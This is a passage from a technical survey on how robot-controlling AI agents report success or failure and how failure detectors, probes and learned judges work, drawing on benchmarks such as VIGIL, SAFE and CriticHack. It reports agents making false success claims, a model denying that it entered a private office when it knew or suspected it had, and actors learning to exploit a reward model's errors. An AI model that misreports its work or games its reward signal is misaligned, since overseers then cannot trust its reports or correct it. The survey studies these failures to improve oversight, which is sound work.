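The form of the report is an appealing but untested explanation, because none of these experiments changed the form while keeping the tasks the same. With "success_claim", the agent must state a verdict when it stops, whereas an agent that calls a completion tool may mean only that it has stopped. Admitting failure is also easy when it takes the same call as claiming success. RUIBench and RoboARCade offered a way to admit failure too, though it may have been less prominent. A simple test would be to add a true-or-false field to RUIBench and run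 it again.

Time budgets seem a less likely explanation. Most RUIBench agents had time left when they stopped, and GPT-6 Astra ran out of time in only three of its CodeActionBench attempts. Another look does use more time in RUIBench, because CodeActionBench doesn't count thinking toward simulated time.

The tasks probably matter, because some failures are much easier to recognise than others. Never reaching a mug is more obvious than leaving one gap slightly too wide in a row of dominoes. In 8 of GPT-6 Astra's 20 failures on CodeActionBench, the records do not confirm that the gripper reached its work area. But the agent correctly reported 14 failures, so at least 6 of those reports came from the 12 attempts that got further, and easy cases cannot explain all of its correct reports. The agent also had more than a camera to judge by, since it could compare the arm's measured position with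 the commanded one, and the prompt told it to trust the measured position.

*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a survey of robots controlled by general-purpose agents, recommends that every evaluation verify completion independently and report the rate of false completion claims. It also recommends reporting budgets, reasoning effort, the number of repetitions and confidence intervals. The counts above suggest that evaluations should also report how many failures ended with no claim, because readers otherwise can't tell an honest agent from one that ran out of time.

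### VIGIL: reaching the goal without reporting it

VIGIL, the evaluation introduced in *Done, But Not Sure* (May 2026), measures both what agents report after a failure and whether they notice when they succeed. Its agents move through simulated houses in 1,000 episodes, 125 for each of eight kinds of task. Some tasks are simple, such as clicking on a visible object or finding one that is out of view. Others combine several steps, such as opening a container, picking up an object and placing it elsewhere. The agent sees one first-person colour image per step and gets no signal that an action worked. It must end each episode by reporting a status such as "success", "fail", "on" or "closed".

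VIGIL gives each episode two scores:

- *World completion*, W, is 1 if the final state of the simulated world meets the goal, and otherwise 0.
- *Benchmark success*, B, is 1 if W is 1, the agent's last action is a report, and the report matches the true state. Otherwise it is 0.

Averaged over episodes, B cannot exceed W, and W − B is the share of episodes in which the agent reached the goal but did not report it correctly. The two main reporting faults are a *false report*, in which the reported status contradicts the true state, and *no report*, in which the agent uses up its steps without reporting anything.

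Two models had almost the same W but very different B. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8 reached the goal in 40.4% of episodes, and InternVL3.5-38B, an open-weight model, did so in 39.9%. Doubao's B was 37.1%, while InternVL's was 17.4%. InternVL reached the goal in 399 episodes and ended 201 of them without a report. After reaching the goal, it mostly kept moving around the house.

In episodes that ended in a correct report, each of the ten models analysed in detail reported success on average 0.9 to 1.9 steps after reaching the goal, so slowness does not explain the missing reports. A model either recognised the result almost at once or carried on without reporting it. A real robot that carried on would waste time and might undo its own work, but it would not have told anyone something false.

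W − B counts only episodes in which the agent reached the goal, so false claims of success after a failure do not affect it. An agent that reported "success" at the end of every manipulation task, regardless of the outcome, would have a gap of zero on those tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 have small gaps, of 1.3 and 4.1 points, but Gemini made false reports in 24.6% of all episodes and Claude in 69.9%.

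Dividing by all episodes also makes the stronger model look better, because it had fewer failures to misreport. Gemini missed the goal in 42.3% of episodes. At most 1.3 percentage points of its false reports can come from episodes in which it reached the goal, so it made a false report in at least 55% of the episodes in which it missed. The same calculation gives at least 70% for GPT-5.4 and at least 88% for Claude Sonnet 4. These models are older than the ones in CodeActionBench (Claude Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025), so the rates are weak evidence about current models. But they show that a model with a good score for reporting successes can still report failures poorly.

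### Reading the state of a lamp

*State verification*, one of VIGIL's eight kinds of task, involves almost no acting. The agent starts in front of an object, such as a lamp or a cabinet, and has five steps to report whether it is on or off, or open or closed. For this task, W means that the state is visible at the end, and B also requires the right answer.

| | All tasks: W | All tasks: B | State verification: W | State verification: B |
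|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% | 95.2% | 90.4% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% | 94.4% | 80.0% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% | 86.4% | 55.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2% | 24.7% | 92.8% | 72.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% | 73.6% | 45.6% |

When the state was visible, Gemini reported it correctly 95% of the time, GPT-5.4 78% and Claude Sonnet 4 62%. An agent that always answered by guessing between two labels would be right about 50% of the time. The agent has hardly any history here that could bias it, and it is not judging its own work. So some wrong reports come from difficulty reading the scene or answering the question, and a fresh context would not fix those.

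The answer format can also cause errors. RoboBrain2.5-4B, a small model trained for robotics, had a W of 94.4% on these tasks but a B of zero, because it answered every one with "success" or "fail" and never used the labels for the object's state. It may have seen that the lamp was on. This is the clearest evidence in either benchmark that the form of a report can change the measured result, but it shows only that a model misused the form, not that the form made a model more or less honest.

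### Telling the agent that an action failed

Perhaps agents report badly because they get stuck. An agent that keeps walking into a table may run out of steps, or may believe that it has arrived. To test this, VIGIL added two signals after each action, one for a target that was too far away to handle and one for a blocked path. Neither signal indicated whether the task was complete. A physical robot could get similar information from its joints and motor controllers.

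| Change in percentage points | W | B | False reports | No report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +13.9 | +13.0 | −9.2 | −4.6 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | +12.1 | +12.6 | −4.6 | −8.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | +8.0 | +12.1 | +4.0 | −17.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | +4.5 | +2.3 | −3.6 | +3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.7 | +0.9 | −23.0 | +8.5 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | −0.6 | +1.5 | −4.0 | +0.7 |

Getting stuck was the main problem for Gemini and Doubao. They reached the goal more often and reported nearly all of the additional successes. InternVL's blocked moves fell from 11.9 to 7.4 per episode, but it still usually failed to report its successes. The experimenters conclude that better execution alone does not fix reporting, which seems right for InternVL.

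Claude Sonnet 4's result deserves a more favourable reading than its B score suggests. Its false reports fell by 23 points, while episodes without a report rose by 8.5 and B rose by 0.9. The remaining 13.6 points presumably went to honest reports of failure or to episodes that the simulator cut off after too many malformed actions, neither of which count towards B. If many of them were honest reports, the signals made the model's reports considerably more trustworthy, even though it completed hardly any more tasks. The model also kept trying for longer, averaging 10.8 steps instead of 6.8.

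Work on text-based agents points the same way. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) studied agents that assert values their software tools never returned. When the input stated that a tool had failed, the agents reported the failure. Most of the fabrication occurred when the input didn't mention a failure and the model had to infer it. Physical failures usually have to be inferred too, since a gripper doesn't send an error message when a cup tips over behind it.

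That may be why Bai and colleagues gained so little from telling the agent when a grasp or placement failed. The agent still had to infer whether the whole task had failed. Many VIGIL tasks need only one successful approach or interaction, so a signal about one action comes closer to showing whether the task succeeded.

### Mistaken reports and knowingly false ones

These rates all compare a report with the actual outcome, not with what the model believed. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026), which proposes honesty testing as a branch of software engineering, judges honesty by whether a report matches the model's belief. Its example is an agent that concludes that a safety check failed but reports that it passed. By this standard, if a robot mistakes a lid resting on a jar for a closed lid and reports it closed, its report is false but honest. If the robot believes the lid is loose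 and reports it closed, the report is dishonest, even if the lid turns out to be tight.

*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested the five latest generally available Claude models in six everyday scenarios. The models responded to each scenario as a written hypothetical and also acted in it by controlling a simulated robot. They were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in writing, but did much worse with the robot, often because they failed to understand their surroundings.

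In the scenario that bears most directly on reporting, Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 simulations, although it knew or suspected that it had. The denial is about the robot's conduct rather than task completion, but it matters for the same reason a completion claim does, because the person receiving it may have no other account of what the robot did. In another scenario, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations, which is a safety failure rather than a reporting failure. The experimenters designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so neither number is an estimate of how often these failures would happen in a home or workplace.

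The figure of 62 combines cases where the model knew it had entered the office with cases where it only suspected it had. A flat denial misleads in both, since it hides at least a doubt, but it is a plain lie only when the model knew. A model that only suspected could truthfully answer that it may have gone in. We also can't calculate from this figure what share of all Fable's denials were dishonest without knowing how many of the other 38 simulations contained a denial that the model believed.

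Several kinds of evidence can indicate what a model believed, and each has a weakness. The model's written reasoning may state that it went through the door, but reasoning can leave things out. The experimenter can also ask the model separately what it takes to be true and compare the answer with its report. MASK, a test of language models described in *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents*, does this with statements that models make under pressure. But a separate question can prompt a judgement that the model had not made when it reported. Images that show the failure are weaker evidence still, because they establish only that the model could have known about it.

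The fresh judge's success in RUIBench therefore doesn't show that the agents recognised their own failures. Sharma and colleagues describe their agents as having ended an episode "believing it was done", which goes further than the count, because an agent's decision to stop shows only what it declared. CodeActionBench's records could help a little more in answering this, because they contain a written report beside each true-or-false claim. If a report described a shoe lying outside the box next to a claim of success, that would suggest the agent had noticed the problem.

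An agent may also report success without having judged the outcome at all, which is neither an error of judgement nor dishonesty. VIGIL measured how far each agent had got when it falsely reported success. For each of the ten models, between 65% and 88% of these reports came at zero progress, meaning that the agent had neither moved closer to its target nor changed anything relevant. The prompt had told agents not to report success merely because a scene looked plausible. Such a model may have misread the scene badly, or it may have used "success" as the ordinary way to end an episode, and VIGIL acknowledges that its test cannot distinguish the two. Claude Sonnet 4, at least, was not short of steps, since it took 6.8 on average and the tasks allowed an average of 21.5.

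The three explanations call for different remedies. If the agent misread the scene, a better camera or a signal that the action failed may correct the report. If it never considered the outcome, a direct question might be enough. Neither remedy offers much protection against an agent that identifies the outcome correctly but reports something else. In that case, checking whether the robot entered the office requires a record that the agent doesn't write, such as a log from the door or the robot's positioning system. The log would also expose an honest mistake, so the robot's owner wouldn't first have to find out whether the agent had identified the outcome correctly.

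## SAFE: reading failure from the acting model's internal activations

A VLA usually outputs only movements, but it also computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called *activations*, which may differ between an attempt that is going well and one that is failing. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training a *probe*, a small classifier that computes a failure score from the activations. Its results are the strongest evidence so far that an acting model's activations can contain usable information about its own failure, even when the model outputs no judgment of its success.

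### From activations to an alarm

Many VLAs plan several movements at a time, and the robot performs some of them before the VLA plans again. Each time the VLA plans, SAFE copies the activations from its last layer, just before the VLA converts them into movements, and condenses them into a single list of numbers. SAFE does not change the VLA.

Gu and colleagues built two versions of the probe. The simpler one gives each decision a value between 0 and 1 and adds up the values so far:

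*s*ₜ = σ(*g*(*e*₁)) + σ(*g*(*e*₂)) + … + σ(*g*(*e*ₜ))

Here *e*₁ to *e*ₜ are the activations at each decision, *g* is a two-layer network, and σ maps its output to a value between 0 and 1. The other version is a network with a memory of earlier decisions (an LSTM), which outputs one score between 0 and 1.

Each training attempt has a single label, success or failure, so nobody has to mark the moment when an attempt went wrong. Training pushes the scores up throughout failed attempts and down throughout successful ones. This wrongly treats the start of a failed attempt as failure, even if the robot had not yet made a mistake. The alarm threshold is set using the scores of successful attempts, so that at most a chosen share of successes should cause a false alarm if new attempts resemble the old ones.

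The probe can't learn without attempts labelled as successes or failures. For the real-robot tests, Gu and colleagues recorded 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks, or 780 attempts. So SAFE still depends on an independent judgement of the outcome, but only during training, not while the robot is working.

### Familiar tasks and new ones

The simulated tests used three VLAs (OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST) on two sets of tasks, with some tasks kept out of the probe's training. The real-robot tests used a single arm running π0-FAST, with 3 of the 13 tasks held out.

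The table gives the *AUC*, the area under the ROC curve, in per cent. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failed attempt gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing gives 50.

| | Simulation, familiar tasks | Simulation, new tasks | Real robot, familiar tasks | Real robot, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, simpler probe | 81.4 | 78.0 | 86.8 | 64.2 |
| SAFE, probe with memory | 82.3 | 77.0 | 77.3 | 58.7 |
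| Distance from stored activations | 81.3 | 73.9 | 80.2 | 59.5 |
| Disagreement between successive plans | 74.2 | 73.7 | 45.2 | 38.0 |
| Model's uncertainty about its output | 55.8 | 61.6 | 53.7 | 48.6 |

The method in the third row uses no trained network. It measures whether the current activations are closer to those from past failures or past successes, using cosine similarity. It does nearly as well as SAFE in simulation, which suggests that most of the useful signal is in the activations, whatever method is used to read them. The averages in the last two rows cover fewer simulated settings because those methods don't work with every VLA.

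The fall from 86.8 to 64.2 on the real robot matters most for anyone who wants to use a probe, because the appeal of a VLA is that it can attempt tasks it wasn't prepared for. Gu and colleagues suggest that the real tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common. In simulation, π0-FAST's activations during failures gathered in one region, which the researchers call a "failure zone", even across different tasks. But π0-FAST mostly failed there by moving the arm erratically into odd positions, sometimes out of the camera's view, so the shared region may reflect a strange arm position more than a general representation of failure. A similar plot of activations from the real robot showed no clear separation.

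The thresholds also became less reliable on new tasks. In three of the five settings, successful attempts set off the alarm more often than the chosen limit allowed.

SAFE's failure score can forecast failure before a task is finished. With π0-FAST in simulation, SAFE flagged 40% of the failures after the first decision, when there was no result to judge. Such a forecast is useful if a person can step in, but it doesn't establish whether the cup is on the shelf now. The probe also missed attempts that looked fine but ran out of time, which human labellers did not recognise as failures until the end either.

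### An erratic arm and the wrong jar

Suppose a robot has to put the salt in a cupboard. In a normal attempt, the simpler probe adds about 0.1 to the score at each decision, and the threshold stays 2 points above the usual total (these numbers are invented). After ten normal decisions, the score is 1 and the threshold is 3. Then the gripper knocks the salt over, and the arm starts to jerk between two positions. If each decision now adds 0.8, the alarm goes off after three more decisions, because the score has reached 3.4 and the threshold has risen only to 3.3.

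Now suppose the robot mistakes the pepper for the salt, but grasps the jar firmly, carries it smoothly and sets it down in the cupboard. The model's activations may resemble those from an ordinary attempt. If each decision then adds 0.1 to the score, the total after 30 decisions is 3, which is below the threshold of 5, so the probe doesn't flag a failure. The probe could catch the mistake if the activations differed between the two jars and the training attempts included similar mix-ups, but neither is guaranteed.

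SAFE's reported detections fall between these two cases. In two simulated attempts, a VLA missed its grasp but moved on to placing the object, much as the VLA in *ReViP* carried on without the cup. The probe flagged both attempts. On the real robot, it caught an arm that froze and an object that slipped from the gripper. In the missed grasps, the VLA continued as if the grasp had worked, but its activations differed measurably from those in a successful attempt.

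### Whose judgement is it?

The experiment supports the conclusion that the VLA's activations contain information from which another network, trained on true outcomes, can predict failure. It doesn't show that the VLA knew it had failed or judged its own performance, because the VLA never answers a question about the result and nothing in the test shows that it uses this information.

The probe is a separate judge with its own weights and training signal. In that respect it is more independent than either VLAC, a model trained both to act and to score its own progress, or an agent that calls "done". But it still depends on the actor, because its only input is the actor's internal activations.

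Information theory makes this dependence precise. Let *X* be everything the actor has received and every movement it has commanded, *E* its activations, and *Y* whether the goal is met now. *I*(*A*; *B*) measures how much knowing *A* reduces uncertainty about *B*. The actor computes *E* from its input, and whatever random noise it adds can affect the scene only through its movements, so:

*I*(*E*; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*)

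The activations therefore can't contain more information about the present result than the actor's inputs and commands do, and they may contain less. If the gripper blocks the camera's view of the cup, the probe can't see the cup either. If the camera captures the pepper's label but the model encodes both jars the same way, the probe can't tell the jars apart, though a second model could still do so from the image.

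The probe gets the actor's plan with almost no extra computation, whereas an outside judge would have to infer it from the robot's movements. A plan to place an object that the gripper isn't holding is a good sign of failure, and it shows up before the arm moves. I(*E*; *Y*) may be smaller than I(*X*; *Y*), but a small network can extract that information in under a millisecond.

Training an equally small probe on another vision model's activations for the same images could show how much the failure predictions depend on the acting model. If that probe predicted failure as well, the acting model's activations would add little to what the images already show. The table includes no such baseline.

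### How much the movements show by themselves

Erratic movement appears in the model's output, so a detector may not need the activations to catch it. *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a probe on two numbers per decision. The first measures how much the new plan differs from the previous one where they overlap in time. The second measures the overall size of the planned movements, since large corrections often come before a failure. The probe also receives the elapsed time and an encoding of the task description.

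Huang and colleagues scored the detectors after the first quarter of each simulated attempt. ActProbe's AUC averaged 77.3 on familiar tasks and 73.8 on new ones, while the average for SAFE's simpler probe fell from 76.2 to 64.8. The researchers' explanation is that activations reflect both how a scene looks and how the model behaves, so a small probe learns too much about the scenes in its training data. That would also fit SAFE's weak results on new real-robot tasks.

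The task description helps ActProbe a lot, so this comparison isn't purely between movements and activations. On five kinds of household task, ActProbe's AUC averaged 76.8 with the right description and 67.3 without one, while SAFE's probe averaged 65.7. Without the description, ActProbe was clearly ahead on two kinds of task, clearly behind on two and level on the fifth.

Neither ActProbe nor SAFE's probe worked well when Huang and colleagues tested them on a real humanoid robot. ActProbe, trained in simulation on a different robot, classified 11 of 24 attempts correctly, and SAFE's probe classified 5 correctly. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been correct on at least 12.

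In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) combined the two sources of information without using any recorded failures. Their detector raises an alarm if the activations are unusually far from those produced on the VLA's training data, or if successive plans are repeatedly inconsistent. They tested it on six real tasks, with roughly 80 attempts per task for each of two VLAs. Their main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which approaches 1 when a detector catches every failure without false alarms. For π0.5, a newer relative of π0, the plan check alone averaged 0.83 over the six tasks, the activation check 0.72, and the combination 0.77. For the other VLA, all three averaged between 0.91 and 0.95.

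By that measure, adding the activations didn't help on average. It did help with some failures in which the robot still moves smoothly, such as retrying the same action forever or falling back on a default motion that doesn't fit the scene. The activation check also tended to raise the alarm earlier, but the plan check did better when the arm became jerky. Together, the two checks added only 1 to 3 milliseconds to each planning step.

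### When the scene changes

Setting the probe's threshold assumes that new attempts will resemble the ones used to set it. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested what happens on a real arm when this assumption fails, using scenes with new objects, clutter, different lighting and altered starting positions. As a remedy, they ran the VLA again with distracting objects or reworded instructions, and used the extra attempts both to train the probe and to set its threshold.

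The table gives F1, here combining the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over nine alarm thresholds.

| | π0 | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFECAST | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Always answering "failure" | 0.73 | 0.77 |

The last row has a high F1 because failures were common. If a fraction *p* of attempts fail, always answering "failure" catches them all and is right with probability *p*, which gives an F1 of 2*p*/(1 + *p*). The values in the table imply that about 58% of π0's attempts failed and 62% of π0-FAST's. Such a detector would be useless in practice, yet neither probe for π0 beat it at any threshold in the experiment. For π0-FAST, the probe did beat it when trained on the extra attempts.

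These experiments are small. For π0, the researchers had only 14 successful attempts under ordinary conditions to set SAFE's threshold with. More variety does not always help either. When Rajaprakash and colleagues pooled many more kinds of change in simulation, including lighting and table textures, the probe generally did worse than with only distracting objects and reworded instructions. A robot's owner would have to guess which changes matter, record attempts under them, and label the results.

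### What the model represented

SAFE's alarm is a single number, so it can't show what went wrong. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) presents MIND, a method that tries to show this. MIND uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers matched features to concepts such as "gripper near the bowl" or "gripper about to close", and counted a match as valid only if it also held on attempts they hadn't used to choose it. When the alarm goes off, MIND lists the concepts that contributed most.

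If the gripper closes just short of a bowl, someone watching can't tell whether the model misjudged the bowl's position or closed too early. If the "about to close" feature is active while the "near the bowl" feature is not, MIND reports an early decision to close.

Ahmed and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these features to act, which SAFE's design cannot show. They held a feature at a high value while the robot moved. With OpenVLA, the arm moved as the feature's name described for 12 of 14 movement concepts. This is good evidence that the model uses its features for direction and gripper commands, but it doesn't show that the model has a feature for its own failure or would act on one.

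In four simulated tasks with π0.5, the named features detected failures with an AUC of 99.1, compared with 98.8 for the full activations, and gave false alarms on 3% of successes instead of 6%. These tests used new starting positions in familiar tasks. On a real arm, the AUC ranged from 60 to 84, and for the main versions of the detector the uncertainty was too large to rule out chance performance. The operator had stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, so there was little failing behavior to detect.

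MIND's explanations were much weaker than its alarms. It named the right type of failure in 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases. On the real robot, where one task was to put a lid on a pot, the features for holding the lid activated briefly in attempts where the robot had never grasped it. This is a real recording of the pepper jar problem, in which even a perfect reading of the activations would give a false picture of the world. Ahmed and colleagues allow for this by wording MIND's explanations to describe only what the model did or didn't represent, not the actual state of the object.

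### Sentinel: a second judge for steady mistakes

Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that their detector can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction, and suggest adding a VLM to catch such cases. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) introduced that pairing with Sentinel in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*. Sentinel's acting models were smaller and each learned a single task, but like many VLAs, they planned ahead in overlapping stretches.

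Sentinel combines two checks, either of which can raise the alarm. The first, a plan check called STAC, samples a batch of possible plans at every decision, compares them with the previous batch over the period both cover, and adds up the differences. The second is an outside VLM that receives the video so far, a task description, the elapsed time and the time limit, and outputs whether the robot is failing.

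The division of labor between STAC and the VLM worked much as Agia and colleagues intended. When simulated robots closing a box failed erratically, STAC caught 99% of the failures and the VLM caught 77%. When the robots failed steadily, for instance by stalling or drifting away, STAC caught only 44%, and adding the VLM raised that to 93%. When the VLM was given a single image instead of video in the box task, it classified every attempt as a failure, including the successful ones.

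Combining STAC with the VLM also produced more false alarms. In the box task, STAC wrongly flagged 6% of successes, the VLM 9% and the pair 13%, close to the 14% we would expect if their false alarms were independent. With a real robot pushing a chair, STAC caught 8 of 10 failures, the VLM 9, and the pair all 10, with one false alarm in 10 successes. That is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about whether their errors are correlated, because even with independent errors there was an 80% chance that STAC's two misses and the VLM's one wouldn't coincide.

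The VLM, GPT-4o in that test, took 14 seconds on average to respond through the cloud. Agia and colleagues therefore used STAC to detect urgent failures, such as flailing, and the VLM to detect failures such as stalling, where the robot can usually wait. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) keeps the same division in its chapter on detecting failures.

Later work has mostly reduced the computation the plan check needs. Sampling many plans is slow with a large VLA. Gu and colleagues found that drawing ten samples instead of one made π0 take 1.5 times as long and π0-FAST 2.2 times as long. Seligmann and colleagues compare just one plan with the next, and their version beat STAC on nearly all of their real tasks. A faster plan check would still miss the pepper in the cupboard, because the robot's plans agreed with one another all the way there.

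## VLAC: one model trained both to act and to score its progress

SAFE adds a judge to an actor that is already trained. A more ambitious approach is to train the actor to judge as well. Acting requires judgement, since a robot that can't tell whether it has grasped a bowl may try to place the bowl without holding it. Judging may also be easier to learn than acting, because a video of someone laying a table shows progress towards a goal even though it contains no robot commands.

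*A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) bases its model, VLAC, on both arguments. VLAC starts from InternVL, an open-weight VLM, and learns to choose movements, score progress and detect whether a task is complete.

### Learning progress from the order of frames

To score progress, VLAC takes two images and a task description, and outputs how far the second image is ahead of the first. The training labels come from time alone. In a video of *T* frames, the label for going from frame *i* to frame *j* is:

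progress = (*j* − *i*) / (*T* − *i*)

The progress label is the fraction of the remaining video that lies between the two frames. In a video of 100 frames, going from frame 40 to frame 70 counts as 30/60, or 50% progress. If the frames are in reverse order, the label is negative. Nobody has to score the videos by hand, so Zhai and colleagues could use more than 3,000 hours of human video and 1,200 hours of robot data.

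These labels make sense only if the videos show steady progress, so the training videos were all successful, efficient demonstrations. A model trained only on these might learn to count any movement as progress, so the researchers made counterexamples from the same videos. Reversed pairs of frames taught the model to give a negative score when a robot undoes its work. Pairs that differed by less than 1% in their pixels got a score of zero. In 5% of pairs, the researchers swapped in the description of a different task and set the score to zero, so that folding a towel scores zero if the instruction was to wash a cup.

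None of these counterexamples is a real failure. A reversed video of someone putting down a cup shows the cup going back up, not tipping over. VLAC's completion labels have the same limit as those in *SEES* because they too depend only on timing. Frames from the first 80% of a demonstration count as unfinished, and those from the last 5% count as finished.

VLAC can alternate between acting and judging with one set of weights, because the prompt determines which job it does. When prompted to compare two images, it outputs a progress score. When prompted to judge whether the robot has finished, it outputs 1 or 0. When prompted for an action, it writes out the next movement in millimetres and degrees.

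Learning to judge progress seems to help the model act. Across five tasks on a real arm, VLAC succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 16% for a version without the progress training. On the bowl task, that version could go on to the placing step without having grasped the bowl, and it never completed the task, while the full model succeeded in 85% of trials.

### Who judged the real robot

Zhai and colleagues then used VLAC for *reinforcement learning*, in which a robot practises a task and training makes the actions that earned high rewards more likely. The four tasks were sweeping rubbish into a bin, putting a bowl on a plate, unfolding a mat, and scooping rice into a cooker. The actor had already learned from nearly 100 human demonstrations. Its success rate rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 practice episodes.

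The researchers also tried three forms of human help during practice. An operator could move the robot and objects into positions where the robot often failed, demonstrate a step it couldn't discover on its own, or supply demonstrations at the start to be replayed throughout training.

| Final success rate | No help during practice | Difficult starting positions | Demonstrations when stuck | Replayed demonstrations |
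|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeping | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Bowl | 80% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Mat | 80% | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Rice | 100% | 80% | 100% | 70% |
| Average | 88% | 90% | 98% | 93% |

The paper gives the second average as 95%, but the four results average 90%. It also states that every form of help improved every task, which the rice results contradict. Each figure comes from only ten trials, and nine successes in ten could come from a true rate of anywhere from about 60% to 98%. Human help more clearly sped up learning, as the robot needed far fewer episodes. Without help, a long run of failures could also damage the actor so badly that it rarely recovered.

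In these runs, a VLAC model with 2 billion parameters acted, while a separate VLAC model with 8 billion parameters supplied the rewards and determined when each task was done. The two models had the same design and similar training, and probably used the same front camera, but they did not share weights, so the runs did not test a network that judges its own work.

Final success depended on written criteria, such as moving the rice without spilling any. Zhai and colleagues do not say who applied them. A person probably did, because people scored partial progress elsewhere in the study. If the larger VLAC model did, it was grading an actor it had trained, and the 90% success rate could include failures it mistook for successes.

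### DexWAC: adding a model of what happens next

*DexWAC* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) took the idea further by training an actor, a critic and a *world model* together. The world model predicts what the cameras will show, and where the robot will be, after a short sequence of movements. The critic estimates how much reward the robot can expect from its current situation. During joint training, the actor and critic belong to one small network, which uses features from the larger world model. Liu and colleagues argue that separate models would have to relearn much of the same information, and that learning to predict and evaluate gives the actor better features.

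To test the second claim, they removed one training goal at a time without changing the architecture.

| Success rate in simulation | Eight tasks with robot hands | 50 two-armed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full training | 68.0% | 88.1% |
| No critic training | 60.8% | 87.4% |
| No prediction of future images or positions | 65.5% | 82.8% |

The critic helped most on the tasks with robot hands, where a small error in timing or position can ruin a grasp. The size of that benefit is uncertain, because the full model's 68.0% was the best of three evaluation runs, and the other two gave 64.3%.

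Neither this experiment nor VLAC's compares shared networks with separate ones. A direct comparison would train an actor and a critic on the same data and goals, once with shared weights and once without, then measure the actor's success and the critic's miss rate. The two studies show that learning to judge can make a model act better, but not whether the shared model judges better than a separate one would. Liu and colleagues tested whether DexWAC recognises successful endings, but not how often it accepts failures.

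DexWAC also separates the actor from the critic after the initial training. It updates a copy of the critic and world model using 400 of the actor's attempts and the original demonstrations, while leaving the actor unchanged. The actor then practised on situations that the world model predicted, which raised its average success from 65.5% to 67.8%. When the critic instead chose from 32 sequences of movements proposed by the actor, average success was 66.6%, but each decision took 3.1 seconds instead of 0.12.

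More practice did not always help. Liu and colleagues suggest that the actor or critic may learn to exploit errors in the predictions, favouring outcomes that score highly but could never happen. Choosing among 32 proposals makes this worse, because the highest-scoring proposal may be the one the critic overrates most.

### How separate reward models learn about failure

A *reward model* is a judge whose scores serve as rewards in training. Developers of separate reward models also need examples of failure. According to *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), *RoboReward* trained a VLM to score each robot video from 1 to 5. It created failures by using other VLMs to write instructions that a recorded attempt does not fulfil. A video of a robot opening a drawer might then count as a failed attempt to close it.

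Liang and colleagues trained their own model, Robometer, on more than a million recordings of robots and people, including real failures. It can be hard to say how far a failed attempt got, so Robometer learns to tell which of two attempts was better. It also learns from reversed videos and mismatched instructions, much as VLAC does. The researchers measured how well it ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts in new scenes, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one. Trained with progress labels alone, it scored 0.31. Adding comparisons raised the score to 0.54, and adding real failures raised it to 0.64.

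VLAC did poorly when Liang and colleagues tested it as a failure detector on 100 new attempts by a real arm, 70 of which had failed. Its F1 averaged 0.16 over seven tasks, compared with 0.81 for Robometer. If F1 measures the detection of failures here, as is usual, VLAC caught no failures on five of the tasks, and Robometer did no better than calling every attempt a failure, which would have scored about 0.82. The comparison is also weak evidence about the effect of shared weights, since the two models had very different training data. VLAC also had no example video to guide it in this test. In its developers' own tests with an example, its progress scores followed the order of the frames much more closely in successful videos than in failed ones.

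A judge's mistakes matter more when its scores control training. In one example from *RoboReward* (2026), Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave full marks to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel where it was supposed to place the toy. Rewarding that attempt teaches the robot to stop too early. In one of Liang and colleagues' experiments on a real arm, training with Robometer's rewards raised a VLA's success rate from 20% to 85%, while training with RoboReward's raised it only to 55%. RoboReward often gave the highest score when the robot had picked up the wrong object, which ended the episode early and reinforced the mistake.

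### Learning to open the wrong drawer

Giving the actor and the judge separate weights does not prevent this problem, because they still share a training signal. As training goes on, the judge misses a growing share of the actor's remaining failures. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the kind of controlled measurement on robots that Wan and colleagues could not find for their survey.

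In their main task, the robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The actor was a small model that learned only this task, and the judge was Robometer, whose weights stayed fixed. For comparison, the researchers also trained the same actor on the true result, which was how far the middle drawer had opened in the simulator. A failed attempt counted as a wrong-drawer failure if the robot pulled the upper drawer more than 2 cm further open. The researchers trained the actors in simulation and then tested them on a real arm, with 120 trials for each row of the table.

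| | Simulation: success | Simulation: wrong drawer | Real arm: success | Real arm: wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer's scores | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the true result | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

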